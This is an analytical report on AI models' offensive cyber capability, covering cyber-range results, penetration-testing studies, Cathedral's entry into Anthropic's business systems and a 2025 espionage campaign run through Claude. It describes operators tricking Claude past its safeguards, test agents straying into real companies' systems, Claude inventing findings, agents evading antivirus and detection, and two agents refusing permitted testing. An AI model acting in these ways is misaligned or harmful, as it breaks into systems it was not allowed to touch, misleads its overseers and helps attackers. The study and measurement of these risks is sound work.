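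The two sets of tests don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI's experts may have chosen more promising targets, given the model more time or helped it. But if Astra can adapt an exploit to a browser's official release in half a day, Irregular's conclusion is better read as a result for its particular challenges than as a limit on the model. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that Irregular found such a limit, because both models also found their way through a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review.

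OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026) introduced a model trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and developed 948 working exploits that raise a user's privileges. In ExploitGym in spring 2026, the best kernel result was GPT-5.5's 22 successes out of 193, with protections off. The two tests used different flaws and conditions, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but 948 is far more kernel exploits than any model produced in ExploitGym.

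An exploit that raises privileges works only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Marlow's intruder could use one to take full control of a Linux server, but only after getting an ordinary account on it.

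## Attacks on simulated company networks

After taking full control of one Linux server, Marlow's intruder would still have to find the separate design server that holds the drawings, work out which accounts can open it and take over one of them. Cyber ranges test whether a model can complete a whole sequence like this in one attempt.

### How testers build and score a range

A cyber range consists of virtual machines, which are simulated computers running real operating systems and software. To build one based on Marlow, testers might create the accounts laptop, a file server, the machine that handles logins and the design server, and connect them as a real company would. They would plant weaknesses that let an attacker move from each machine to the next. The model would start with control of the laptop, some hacking tools and an objective. After each attempt, the testers would restore every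 machine to its original state.

AISI's early ranges follow this pattern. Experts arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps that, according to AISI, starts from initial network access. A model that finishes such a chain can spread through a network but may not be able to break into one.

Testers usually report how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average. When no model can finish, the step count can still be used to distinguish a model that gets nowhere from one that gets most of the way. But it's a poor measure of how close a model is to finishing. A model that completes 16 of 32 steps may be unable to complete the 17th, and steps differ in difficulty because the builders decide where one ends and the next begins.

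### Why whole attacks lag behind single steps

In the earlier example of an attack with 32 independent steps, a 95% success rate per step gave only a 19% chance of finishing. Even 98% gives only 52% without retries, but retries change these figures a great deal:

| Success rate per try | Finishes with one try per step | With up to two tries | With up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
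| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | over 99% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% | over 99% |

A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap. If a model went from 90% to 98% on single steps, its scores on self-contained challenges would rise by eight percentage points. Its chance of finishing a 32-step attack without retries would rise from 3% to 52%. This is one reason models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often within a few months.

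The ability to retry can matter more than the success rate on each try. A model that gets each step right only 80% of the time would almost never finish a long attack with one try per step, but with three it would finish more than three-quarters of the time. Retrying only helps if the model detects that a step has failed, the failure does not prevent another try, and the cause can change between tries. A model can correct a mistyped command, but if it is wrong about how the login server works, it may fail in the same way every time.

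It's therefore hard to infer much about single steps from a finish rate. A model that finishes three attempts in ten might have a 96% chance of passing each of the 32 steps, or it might always pass 31 of them and have a 30% chance at the other. Readers can tell which is true from the records of the failed attempts, because the failures would be spread along the chain in the first case and all at the same step in the second.

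### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, compared with about 12 hours for the longest of AISI's self-contained challenges. Cooling Tower has only seven steps and models an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

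Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, which no publicly released model had done before. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks, so the ability was no longer confined to one company's models.

| Model | When AISI reported it | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
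|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Spring 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

After the first tests, Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version saved later in training. Both checkpoints had the same name, so some accounts give the model's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10 attempts and others as 6 of 10. Both figures are correct, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives them side by side. AISI concludes that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release.

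The two results on The Last Ones are weak evidence of such a jump by themselves. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes in ten about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had solved that range before. The later checkpoint also did better on AISI's other cyber tests.

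Cooling Tower's steps seem to be much harder than those of The Last Ones. The same checkpoint finished The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and Cooling Tower, which has seven, in 3 of 10. If all the steps in a range were equally difficult and the model had one try at each, its success rate per step would be about 98% in The Last Ones and 84% in Cooling Tower. The number of steps is therefore a bad guide to a range's difficulty.

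Both ranges are small and undefended, and scores on them would probably have been higher without AISI's limit on tokens.

### Larger networks and longer scenarios

With a planted chain, the builders know exactly what a model has to do, but real networks also contain many dead ends. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University released in June, includes more of these. Its eight simulated networks have 156 internal machines and include services with no usable weakness. An intruder can't reach most machines directly and has to work out which ones lead to others.

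A separate part of the benchmark tests breaking into websites, using 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Some of these vulnerabilities are publicly known, some were unknown to the software's makers, and the researchers planted others. The AI system gets only the site's address and has to find the vulnerable pages itself.

Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, each a model with a scaffold. The best was GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex:

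| | No hints | With more concrete hints |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% |
| Spreading through a network | 31.7% | 46.3% |

For web applications, the fullest hints name the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. Hints raised the number of successes from about 18 of the 110 vulnerabilities to 36. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in knowing where to look. Inside the networks, hints could include a map of the network and its known vulnerabilities. Even with hints, GPT-5.5 failed more than half of these network tasks, which suggests that it also had trouble carrying out the attacks the hints pointed to.

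These percentages don't conflict with GPT-5.5's 3 of 10 on The Last Ones. The network score seems to be the share of machines that a system took over, because Liu and colleagues count 266 test items, the sum of the 110 vulnerabilities and the 156 machines. A system could take over a third of the machines in every network without completing a single attack. Liu and colleagues also set their own limit on how many actions a system could take.

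Some of the networks had defences, including security software and honeypots, which are fake systems meant to attract and expose intruders. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past the security software, but they also set off honeypots, left warning signs and performed inconsistently between runs. Liu and colleagues concluded that current systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. That conclusion was fair for the models they tested, but much stronger ones came out within months.

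The systems also found flaws that the researchers hadn't known about, including a zero-day in ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI. A simulated network that runs real software can therefore have more ways through it than its builders planned.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios that test whether a model can plan an attack, adapt as it goes and recover from failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate was 27%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 59%. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

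Models can be much less reliable at whole attacks than at the skills those attacks require. On Irregular's short challenges, Sol scored 94% on network attack and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts at the long scenarios. Imperfect reliability on short tasks can't fully explain the gap, because Astra scored 100% on both kinds of short challenge and still failed 41% of its scenario attempts. The long scenarios must contain difficulties that those short challenges leave out, and choosing what to do next is probably one of them.

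Astra's average success rate on the nine scenarios it could solve was about 66%, with each scenario weighted equally. That would be good enough for an attacker who can start again, but one who gets a single chance before the defenders react would fail about a third of the time, even on these scenarios.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced Zero Energy, a range designed to last longer than its earlier ones. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build the range, according to Zorz, and the NCSC helped to review its security architecture. The designers used threat modelling, working out in advance how someone might attack the network and closing off those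 routes.

The network runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and permissions. AISI divided it into three "forests" for everyday corporate work, network management and research. Each forest has its own accounts and administrators, so someone who takes over the corporate forest doesn't automatically control the research forest. If Marlow used the same design, its drawings would be in a different forest from the clerk's laptop.

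The network also had protections against common attack methods. Administrators had a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, so that they wouldn't type passwords with broad access into an ordinary office machine. The machines signed or encrypted the traffic between them, which makes it hard for an intruder to impersonate one of them or alter its messages. The network also ran endpoint protection, which is software that blocks malicious activity on each machine.

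The models began on a computer that could contact the network, but they had no account on the network. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network and prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI had not planted a route for them to find, so it had no list of steps for awarding partial credit.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
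|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took almost three times as long, but many headlines said that the model took five hours. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI spent on the range. A comparison with human experts attacking the same network would be more useful, because building a network takes much longer than attacking it.

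The Astra models' method was new for AISI's ranges. According to the technical report that Zorz quotes, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. If AISI hadn't seen such research in its earlier ranges, the models had probably gained more than reliability, although a modest gain in reliability can be enough to go from no successes to near-certain success, as the step calculation shows.

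*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had thought the range would go unsolved "for a lot longer". Models solved it the first time AISI used it. Thesis9 adds that AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

### How much 12 out of 12 proves

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate on this range could be below 100%. If the true rate were 74%, it would still have about a 1-in-37 chance of succeeding in all 12. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, the lower end is about 72%.

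Even a 74% success rate would be very high for an attacker who can retry for a couple of hundred dollars, since at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 93% of the time.

The interval applies only to Zero Energy, the network attacked in all 23 successful runs. Those runs show that the models can beat it repeatedly. A thousand more would make the success rate there more precise, but AISI would still have results from only one hardened network and wouldn't know how the models would do against another with a different design.

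### The conditions of the test

The most important flaw in the test was that AISI had misconfigured the network's router. AISI meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the error let the models reach protected internal services and login servers from the start, though without credentials. AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

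Zero Energy is therefore weak evidence about initial access. The comparison with The Last Ones is still fairly sound, because that range also starts after the attacker has got in. Getting in isn't always the hard part of a real attack, since employees like Marlow's might give away a password or open a malicious file. Zero Energy had no employees to trick.

Endpoint protection blocked some activity automatically, but no security team or defensive AI was watching the network to investigate alerts or cut off machines. This probably made a large difference, because the median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours, and the better of the two teams in CISA's exercise isolated the affected machines within minutes. Running experiments on hardened services may also create a lot of unusual activity for a team to notice. But the other organisation in CISA's exercise noticed nothing until CISA told it.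 The test can't show whether the models would have stayed hidden, because they had no reason to try.

AISI also had to turn off a Windows protection called virtualization-based security, which did not work well in the range because the computers were themselves virtual. This protection creates an isolated area inside each computer that can keep login secrets out of reach of the rest of Windows. Intruders often use stolen login secrets to move from one machine to another, so turning the protection off could have made this lateral movement considerably easier. A company that had followed the rest of Zero Energy's design would probably have the protection on.

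The systems' patches dated from before September 2026. This weakens the result under the strict definition of a hardened target, which requires full patching. However, the systems were still better patched than those of ordinary companies, since organisations take a median of 87 days to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Thesis9 reports that the models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up newly published exploits for the unpatched flaws and would have had to work out any such flaw themselves.

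Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks, which could have made the attack easier or harder, because the models had less to search but also fewer weaknesses to find. It had no forgotten old servers, which are often the easiest way through a real network. It also had no cloud services, although most organisations now manage their accounts at least partly through a cloud provider. Zorz quotes AISI's remark that "a fully on-premises network is unusual today". The result shows that the models can defeat a well-designed on-premises Windows network, but testing them on the cloud systems that most companies depend on would require a different range.

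AISI describes the objective as narrow because the models only had to recover one administrator's password in its scrambled form. They didn't have to steal files, keep their access for months or damage anything. This limitation seems less serious than the others, because an intruder with administrative control of Marlow's research systems could give themselves permission to open the drawings.

OpenAI's safeguards were off during the test, which affects who could carry out such an attack more than whether the models are capable of it. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards after AISI's tests, and gives a version with fewer refusals to a smaller group of approved security professionals. An ordinary user who asks the public model to break into Marlow should get a refusal, but the test did not measure how hard it would be to get around the safeguards.

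GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range, so the head start, the missing protection and the older patches did not by themselves make Zero Energy easy. The Astra models may still have needed these advantages to succeed, and only a test without them could settle that.

### A floor or a ceiling

AISI reads the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve performance. Once a model solves a range every time, the range can't measure how much more the model could do. AISI also says the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

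The scores are a floor on the models' ability under the conditions AISI tested, because more effort would be unlikely to make the models worse at attacking Zero Energy. But several of those conditions favoured the attacker. A model could have far more ability than Zero Energy can measure and still fail against the same network with the router fixed, the missing protection on and a good security team on duty. The result is much better evidence that network design alone can't be relied on to stop an intruder who is already inside than that models could beat a well-defended network.

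The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That advice fits the evidence well, because having fewer exposed systems makes initial access harder, and the models largely skipped that stage.

AISI plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Until it does, nobody can say whether OpenAI's models are unusual. The next version of the range will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the models succeed from the inside but fail from the outside, that will show the router error mattered a great deal.

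## Live networks, detection and the best-protected targets

AISI built Zero Energy to resist a skilled intruder. Some organisations, including leading AI companies, also have to plan for foreign intelligence agencies, which can spend years on one target and bribe its staff. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

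### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) set out five levels of security for weights. It defined each level by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
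| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns the top security level into detailed requirements, describes level 5 attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The experts scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, each of which has a matching security level. Organisations need a defence from the level of the weakest attackers who could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, so organisations need defences against them only at level 4 or 5.

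Twelve of the 38 methods involve physical access or recruiting people, ranging from bribing an employee to an armed break-in. An AI system that can only send commands over a network can't carry out a break-in, though it might help someone plan one. Much of what separates a level 5 organisation from an ordinary one therefore has little to do with hacking. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scale to research secrets and finds that the top two levels could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on staff travel and remote work. Some of these measures might take years to prepare.

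The same defences can drop down the scale as attackers improve. RAND's experts scored what attackers could do at the time and warned that this might change substantially. A company that could keep out amateurs but not professionals in 2024 no longer meets even level 1 if an amateur can now run a model that hacks as well as a professional.

### Where the tests fall on the scale

A level covers an organisation's staff, buildings and suppliers as well as its computers, so any placement of a simulated network is rough.

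On the scale by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, The Last Ones belongs at level 1 or below, because it was small and weakly defended and its builders had planted a path through it. Zero Energy is harder to place, but level 2 with some level 3 features seems about right. Its separate forests resemble the network segmentation introduced at level 3. But level 3 also includes controls on insiders and checks on suppliers, and Zero Energy had no employees and nobody monitoring it. Its patches were also out of date.

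Irregular's FrontierCyber tests single products, which don't have a level of their own. GPT-6 Astra solved none of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, but a level 5 organisation would put more layers of protection around even an Elite product. None of these targets comes close to level 4 or 5.

Leading AI companies may not be there either. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most of them were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, but stressed that nobody states this publicly. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was retiring old services, blocking outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts that can access model weights. These changes are consistent with the estimate, but they are only weak evidence of Anthropic's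 level because even a very secure company keeps making improvements.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) let AI agents and ten human professionals search for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks contained about 8,000 machines, some reachable from the internet and others only through the university's private connection.

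Every entrant had an account with a student's permissions. The professionals received $2,000 each and could work for up to ten hours over four days.

The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, is a scaffold in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other models. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. One version used GPT-5 for everything. The other used a mix of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to supervise and Claude Sonnet 4 for the individual tasks. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

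Entrants earned between 1 point (for an informational finding) and 8 points (for a critical flaw), plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. The table shows the top four entrants and the other AI agents that found something.

| Place | Entrant | Valid findings | Invalid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 |
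| 3 | Human professional | 8 | 0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Human professional | 13 | 0 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would have come third on the number of valid findings and second on severity alone. The winner had researched the network extensively before the official start. But this was one contest on one network, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for meaningful statistical tests.

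False alarms were a clear weakness of ARTEMIS. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings, while almost half of the findings from its GPT-5 version were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with anything that required a graphical interface. Eight of the professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access device. ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same device and moved on. None of the professionals got into one old server because their browsers could not load its login page, but ARTEMIS did.

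The paper's abstract compares "certain" versions of ARTEMIS, at $18 an hour, with professionals at $60. The $18 rate is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The mixed version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional at that rate. Its cost advantage looks larger against what the study paid people. Over the ten hours that counted, the mixed version cost about $66 per valid finding and the GPT-5 version about $30. The professionals cost about $290 per valid finding, counting a flaw again each time a different person reported it. These figures exclude the cost of the staff who supervised the agents and checked the findings.

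The scaffold mattered far more on the live university network than on puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the Cybench challenges with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold. On the university network, GPT-5 beat half of the professionals with ARTEMIS and came last with CyAgent. Three other agents found nothing. Two of them, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals.

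Lin and colleagues also gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that it had missed but people had found. It found each one with at least one level of hint, so its main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be. This was also a large part of GPT-5.5's difficulty with web applications in the Fudan University benchmark.

The study provides very little evidence about getting past defenders. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it at any time. ARTEMIS was good at finding ways in, but the study didn't require entrants to complete an intrusion by reaching a particular file or machine. The best professionals tended to use one flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported the flaw and started on something else.

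The network was also not especially secure. Every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave system- or administrator-level access. RAND's level 2 is supposed to stop a professional looking for easy opportunities, so the machines these professionals got into were probably below that level. The university's more sensitive systems may have been more secure, because it requires stronger protection for them.

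The models are much older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which would probably do better in the same scaffold. Nobody can check this on the same network, because the university has fixed the flaws.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in third-party business software. Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

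The 12 hours cover only Cathedral's successful attack on ordinary business software. According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, which was better protected.

Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic disabled the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

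The two companies disagree about what the entry means. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarm, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. According to 凤凰网, he considered the problem serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but added that connecting outside software to company systems is difficult for everyone.

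It isn't clear how much Cathedral's staff guided the agents. Switching from Anthropic's own software to a supplier's was probably the most important decision in the attack, and a person may have made it. The case shows that agents can help attackers get into a leading AI company's business systems quickly, but not that the agents could have done it alone.

It also reveals little about how well Anthropic protects its weights. RAND's assessment counts an attack method as successful only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this one did. Research secrets can leak even when the weights stay safe. Some of the Slack messages were about advanced AI models, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough to give away an important method.

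### Who noticed

Anthropic detected Cathedral only after the agents had got in. In 2026, AI models also strayed out of security tests and into companies' systems, and not every company noticed. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, raised the alarm about an intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its own test agent was responsible, according to The Record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered three companies undetected. Anthropic discovered those intrusions by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*.

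Anthropic's models treated the real companies as part of their exercise and had no obvious reason to hide, so these cases don't measure how well the models can hide. Detection depended mostly on how closely each company was watching.

In some of the Fudan University ranges, another AI agent defends the network by responding to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues also use decoys, which make up 113 of the 156 machines in their networks.

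When antivirus software deleted a program that an agent had installed to keep its access, the agent could often alter the program and quickly get back in. The agents were much worse at adapting to defences that only recorded what they did, such as honeypots.

When a command fails, an agent sees an error and can try something else, but it gets no message when a successful command alerts the defenders. It has to predict what they can see, and it may not learn that it was wrong until they cut off its access.

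### Two readings of the flat evasion score

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on evasion, at 52% and 51%, even though Astra was much better at long scenarios and at attacking real products.

Evading detection could be a bottleneck. Better knowledge of software and more persistence help a model find flaws and complete long attacks, but they don't reveal what a particular company's security team is watching. Persistence can even hurt an attack, because each retry may trigger another alert. If evasion is a bottleneck, models will keep improving on undefended ranges while making much slower progress against companies with good monitoring.

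The flat score could also mean that developers haven't trained models to be stealthy and testers have hardly measured stealth. Developers can easily reward a model for finding a flag because a computer can check the result. Rewarding stealth requires a realistic defender, which is expensive to build, and developers worried about misuse have good reason not to teach stealth at all. A skill that nobody has worked on can stay flat for a long time and then improve quickly once someone works on it.

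Irregular's evasion test appears to be small, judging by its own figures. Irregular has 22 short challenges across network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. Astra solved 20 of them at least once and scored 100% on both network attack and vulnerability research, so the two it never solved must be evasion challenges. Its evasion average was 52%, which is possible with two zeros only if there are at least five evasion challenges. If there were seven, going from always failing one to always solving it would raise the score by 14 points, and Astra's average on the five it could solve would be about 73%.

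With so few challenges, a one-point difference could reflect a modest improvement, no change or a modest decline. The two unsolved challenges may be very hard, or they may require something the model could not have known. The result is stronger evidence of a need for more evasion tasks than of a limit on what models can do. But Astra's large gains on other tests give the bottleneck explanation some support, because if general ability were enough for stealth, its evasion score should probably have improved somewhat too.

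A more useful experiment would put the same model on the same monitored network twice, once with no instruction about stealth and once with a penalty for every alert. If the alerts fell sharply and the model still reached its goal, models would already have much of the skill needed to avoid detection but not be using it. If the model failed to reach its goal under the penalty, stealth would look like a real obstacle.

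Models can also become harder to stop without becoming stealthier, because a faster attack gives defenders less time. Suppose that defenders have a fixed chance of discovering and stopping the intruder in each hour. The table applies this to the times that AISI measured on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching:

| Chance of being stopped, per hour | GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) |
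|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% finish | 86% finish | 95% finish |
| 5% | 11% | 45% | 76% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 3% | 31% |

At 5% an hour, the newer model's speed alone would raise its chance of finishing from 11% to 45%. Real defenders, though, react to suspicious actions rather than to the passing of time, so a model that performs the same actions three times as fast may set off just as many alarms. Speed would still help if the defenders took hours to read those alarms, but it would help much less against a team like the faster one in CISA's exercise, which isolated machines within minutes.

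### Targets beyond these tests

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so an attacker must first get something inside it. RAND's list of methods includes gaining digital access to such networks, and its experts disagreed much more about methods of this kind than about ordinary hacking. The Last Ones, Zero Energy and the Fudan ranges all give the model a connection to its target at the start, so they do not test whether an AI system could persuade an employee to carry in an infected device, or what the system could achieve once the device was inside and could no longer receive its instructions.

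Physical control systems have had slightly more attention. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of one. A real water utility that uses Marlow's pumps would be different. It might have decades-old equipment, mechanical safety valves that work independently of the computers, and operators who can take over by hand. An attacker could control the utility's computers and still fail to cause serious damage. Testers can't easily check this at a working utility, because a mistake could cut off someone's water.

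Spies often want to remain in a network for months. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups, such as those working for states, go undiscovered for years. In the Fudan benchmark, some machines restart periodically, so an agent must be able to regain access, but each task lasts at most two hours. Over several months, a company will change passwords, install patches and replace computers, any of which could remove or expose an intruder. Even a 1% chance of discovery each day leaves only a 40% chance of lasting 90 days. An agent that stays inactive most of the time might do better, and it would cost very little to run.

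Defenders can use AI too. A model could read every alert at Marlow within seconds, including the one at three in the morning. Its main problem would be false alarms. If Marlow's systems handle 10,000 sign-ins a day and the model wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it interrupts legitimate work ten times a day. The company may soon require a person to approve each block, which would bring back the delay a fast attacker needs.

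The Fudan defender is an early version of this kind of test, but an attacker's results against one AI defender may not hold against a better model, or against the same model if it is allowed to disconnect machines without permission.

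## Break-ins to real organisations

In a real break-in, an AI agent faces whatever old servers, careless employees and security teams the victim has. In some cases, spies or criminals have used agents to attack targets they chose. In others, a model taking a security test has entered the systems of a real organisation that nobody had asked it to attack.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

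In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

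The operators picked the targets and convinced Claude that it was helping with legitimate defensive testing. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted through stolen data. It needed a person's approval before exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and a person also had to approve which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

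Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several a second, but doesn't explain how it divided the work into units. The human share of the time could be even smaller, since ten minutes out of just over four hours is 4%. But people's share was much larger when measured by importance, because they chose every target and could stop an attack at each approval point. The campaign therefore wasn't autonomous intrusion in the strict sense, though it was a big change from a case Anthropic had found that June, in which people directed the attack throughout.

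Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, because an agent that regularly mistook useless passwords for working ones could hardly have taken over Zero Energy in all 12 runs with nobody checking its work.

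The group relied mostly on free tools that professional testers also use. Anthropic later compared attackers and found that this group had used about as many techniques as attackers it considered a medium risk. The group was unusual because an agent coordinated these techniques.

Critics questioned the strength of the published evidence because Anthropic's report contains no network addresses, code samples or other traces that would let a company search its own records for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check the number of successes, the link to China or the 80–90% figure. Critics also wondered why Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American product when they could run a Chinese model privately. This objection is weaker, because the group may have wanted a better coding agent and accepted that it would eventually lose its accounts.

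Anthropic also saw only the part of the operation that went through Claude. If the operators did other work by hand or with other software, Anthropic would have missed it and overestimated the model's share.

### ARTEX and the spread of agent frameworks

The 2025 group had to build its own software to coordinate Claude. Since the summer of 2026, attackers have been able to download a similar tool called ARTEX. It is an open-source agent framework for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that red teams carry out. ARTEX works with many language models and can automate an attack from reconnaissance to copying data.

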